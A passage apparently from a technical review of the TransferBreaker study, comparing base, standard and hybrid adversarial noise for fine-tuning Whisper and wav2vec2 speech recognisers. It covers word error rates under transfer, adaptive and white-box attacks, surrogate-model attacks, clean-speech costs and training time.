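Base noise worked far better than standard noise against the transfer attack, although the tuned model's own gradients produce stronger attacks on it. *TransferBreaker* attributes this to the difficulty of the task, since standard noise requires the model to resist every direction in which it is weak, while base noise covers only the directions that this attacker can find. Doubling the length of standard fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On Polish, it lowered Whisper Medium's WER under the transfer attack from 44.0% to 41.5%, compared with 22.4% for base noise.

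The researchers also tried other attacks computed on the public model, including PGD with 1,000 steps and versions designed to transfer well. The strongest raised the mixture's WER at most about 4 points more than the paper's main attack did, so the mixture's advantage over standard noise on this test looks solid.

### Why base noise fails against an adaptive attacker

Base noise can miss perturbations that raise the tuned model's loss, as the linear approximation used earlier for FGSM shows. Suppose that a recording has two samples and the tuned model's loss has gradient (3, −4). If both components of the public model's gradient are positive, base noise raises both samples by ε and changes the tuned model's loss by 3ε − 4ε = −ε. Because this noise lowers the loss, training on it does not push the model to change. But an attacker who raises the first sample by ε and lowers the second by ε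 increases the loss by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε.

The public model never changes during training, and the attack starts from the clean recording, so each recording should get nearly the same noise in every epoch. Fine-tuning on base noise is therefore closer to augmenting the data with a fixed set of noisy recordings than to adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it. The tuned model can learn to resist that noise while keeping other weaknesses.

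A surrogate that has been through the same training also resists noise from the public model, so an attacker can use its gradients to find noise that still works. The average word error rate of the models trained on base noise rose from 23.0% under the transfer attack to 56.7% under the adaptive one. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar loss on speaker identification when they tuned their attack to feature compression.

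The mixture does better because, on average, half of its batches use gradients from the tuned model itself. The researchers credit the blending of the two gradients, but their comparisons suggest that blending adds little against a surrogate. Models trained on base and standard noise together, without blending, had an average WER of 45.2% under the adaptive attack, compared with 44.5% for models trained with blending but no penalty on the features. Blending had a clearer benefit under the transfer attack, where the WER was 26.6% with it and 28.9% without. The researchers ran no repeats because of the computation involved, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

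### Close to standard fine-tuning under white-box attack

The mixture's WER under white-box attack was within 0.6 points of standard fine-tuning for all four combinations of model and language. This is surprising, since standard fine-tuning trains the model directly against such an attack. *TransferBreaker* attributes the result to hybrid noise concentrating on weaknesses that different models share, many of which a white-box attacker would also use. A simpler explanation is that even a partial contribution from the tuned model's gradients is enough to reduce its steepest slopes. The white-box test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not include the mixture without its penalty, or base and standard noise without blending.

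Although the two methods are equally robust, both remain vulnerable to white-box attacks. The mixture's white-box WER ranged from 54.5% to 61.0%, more than one error for every two words. The researchers acknowledge that these rates are high and call white-box robustness an open problem, made worse in speech recognition because errors add up over a sentence. The worst-case WER may be even higher, since this test used a single attack of 50 steps.

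Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the target, with only the random seed changed, produced WERs from 45.2% to 53.4%, about 8 to 9 points below the white-box attack. When the surrogate was trained on other recordings, combining six of its checkpoints raised the WER by only about 2 points over using a single model.

### Clean errors and training time

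Across all four models and three languages, the mixture raised the average clean WER from 16.4% to 18.9%, while standard adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 20.3%. On Polish speech compressed for a mobile phone network, however, Whisper Medium had a WER of 15.6% with the mixture and 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the mixture was 2.4 points worse on clean speech. The other two models tested this way also did better with the mixture, much as FGSM noise had improved results on noisy speech in 2018.

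The training times below are for one epoch on 30 hours of Polish, using a single consumer graphics card.

| Model | Ordinary | Standard noise | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 0.42 hours | 2.91 hours | 5.20 hours |
| wav2vec2 Large XLSR | 0.14 hours | 1.00 hours | 1.80 hours |

The mixture takes about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning. Most of the extra time comes from hybrid noise, which needs gradients from two models at every step. A batch with base noise needs ten attack gradients and one with hybrid noise needs 20, so the average is 15, compared with ten for standard noise. Fine-tuning Whisper Medium for four epochs took about 21 hours, which is practical for a small language collection but would be a serious burden at 1,000 hours of speech. The fine-tuned recogniser runs as fast as the original.

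Adversarial training on waveform noise gave little protection against the vocoder attack from *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. On a smaller Whisper model, it lowered the word error rate from 61% to 9% under PGD noise computed on the public model, but only from 75% to 71% under the vocoder attack.
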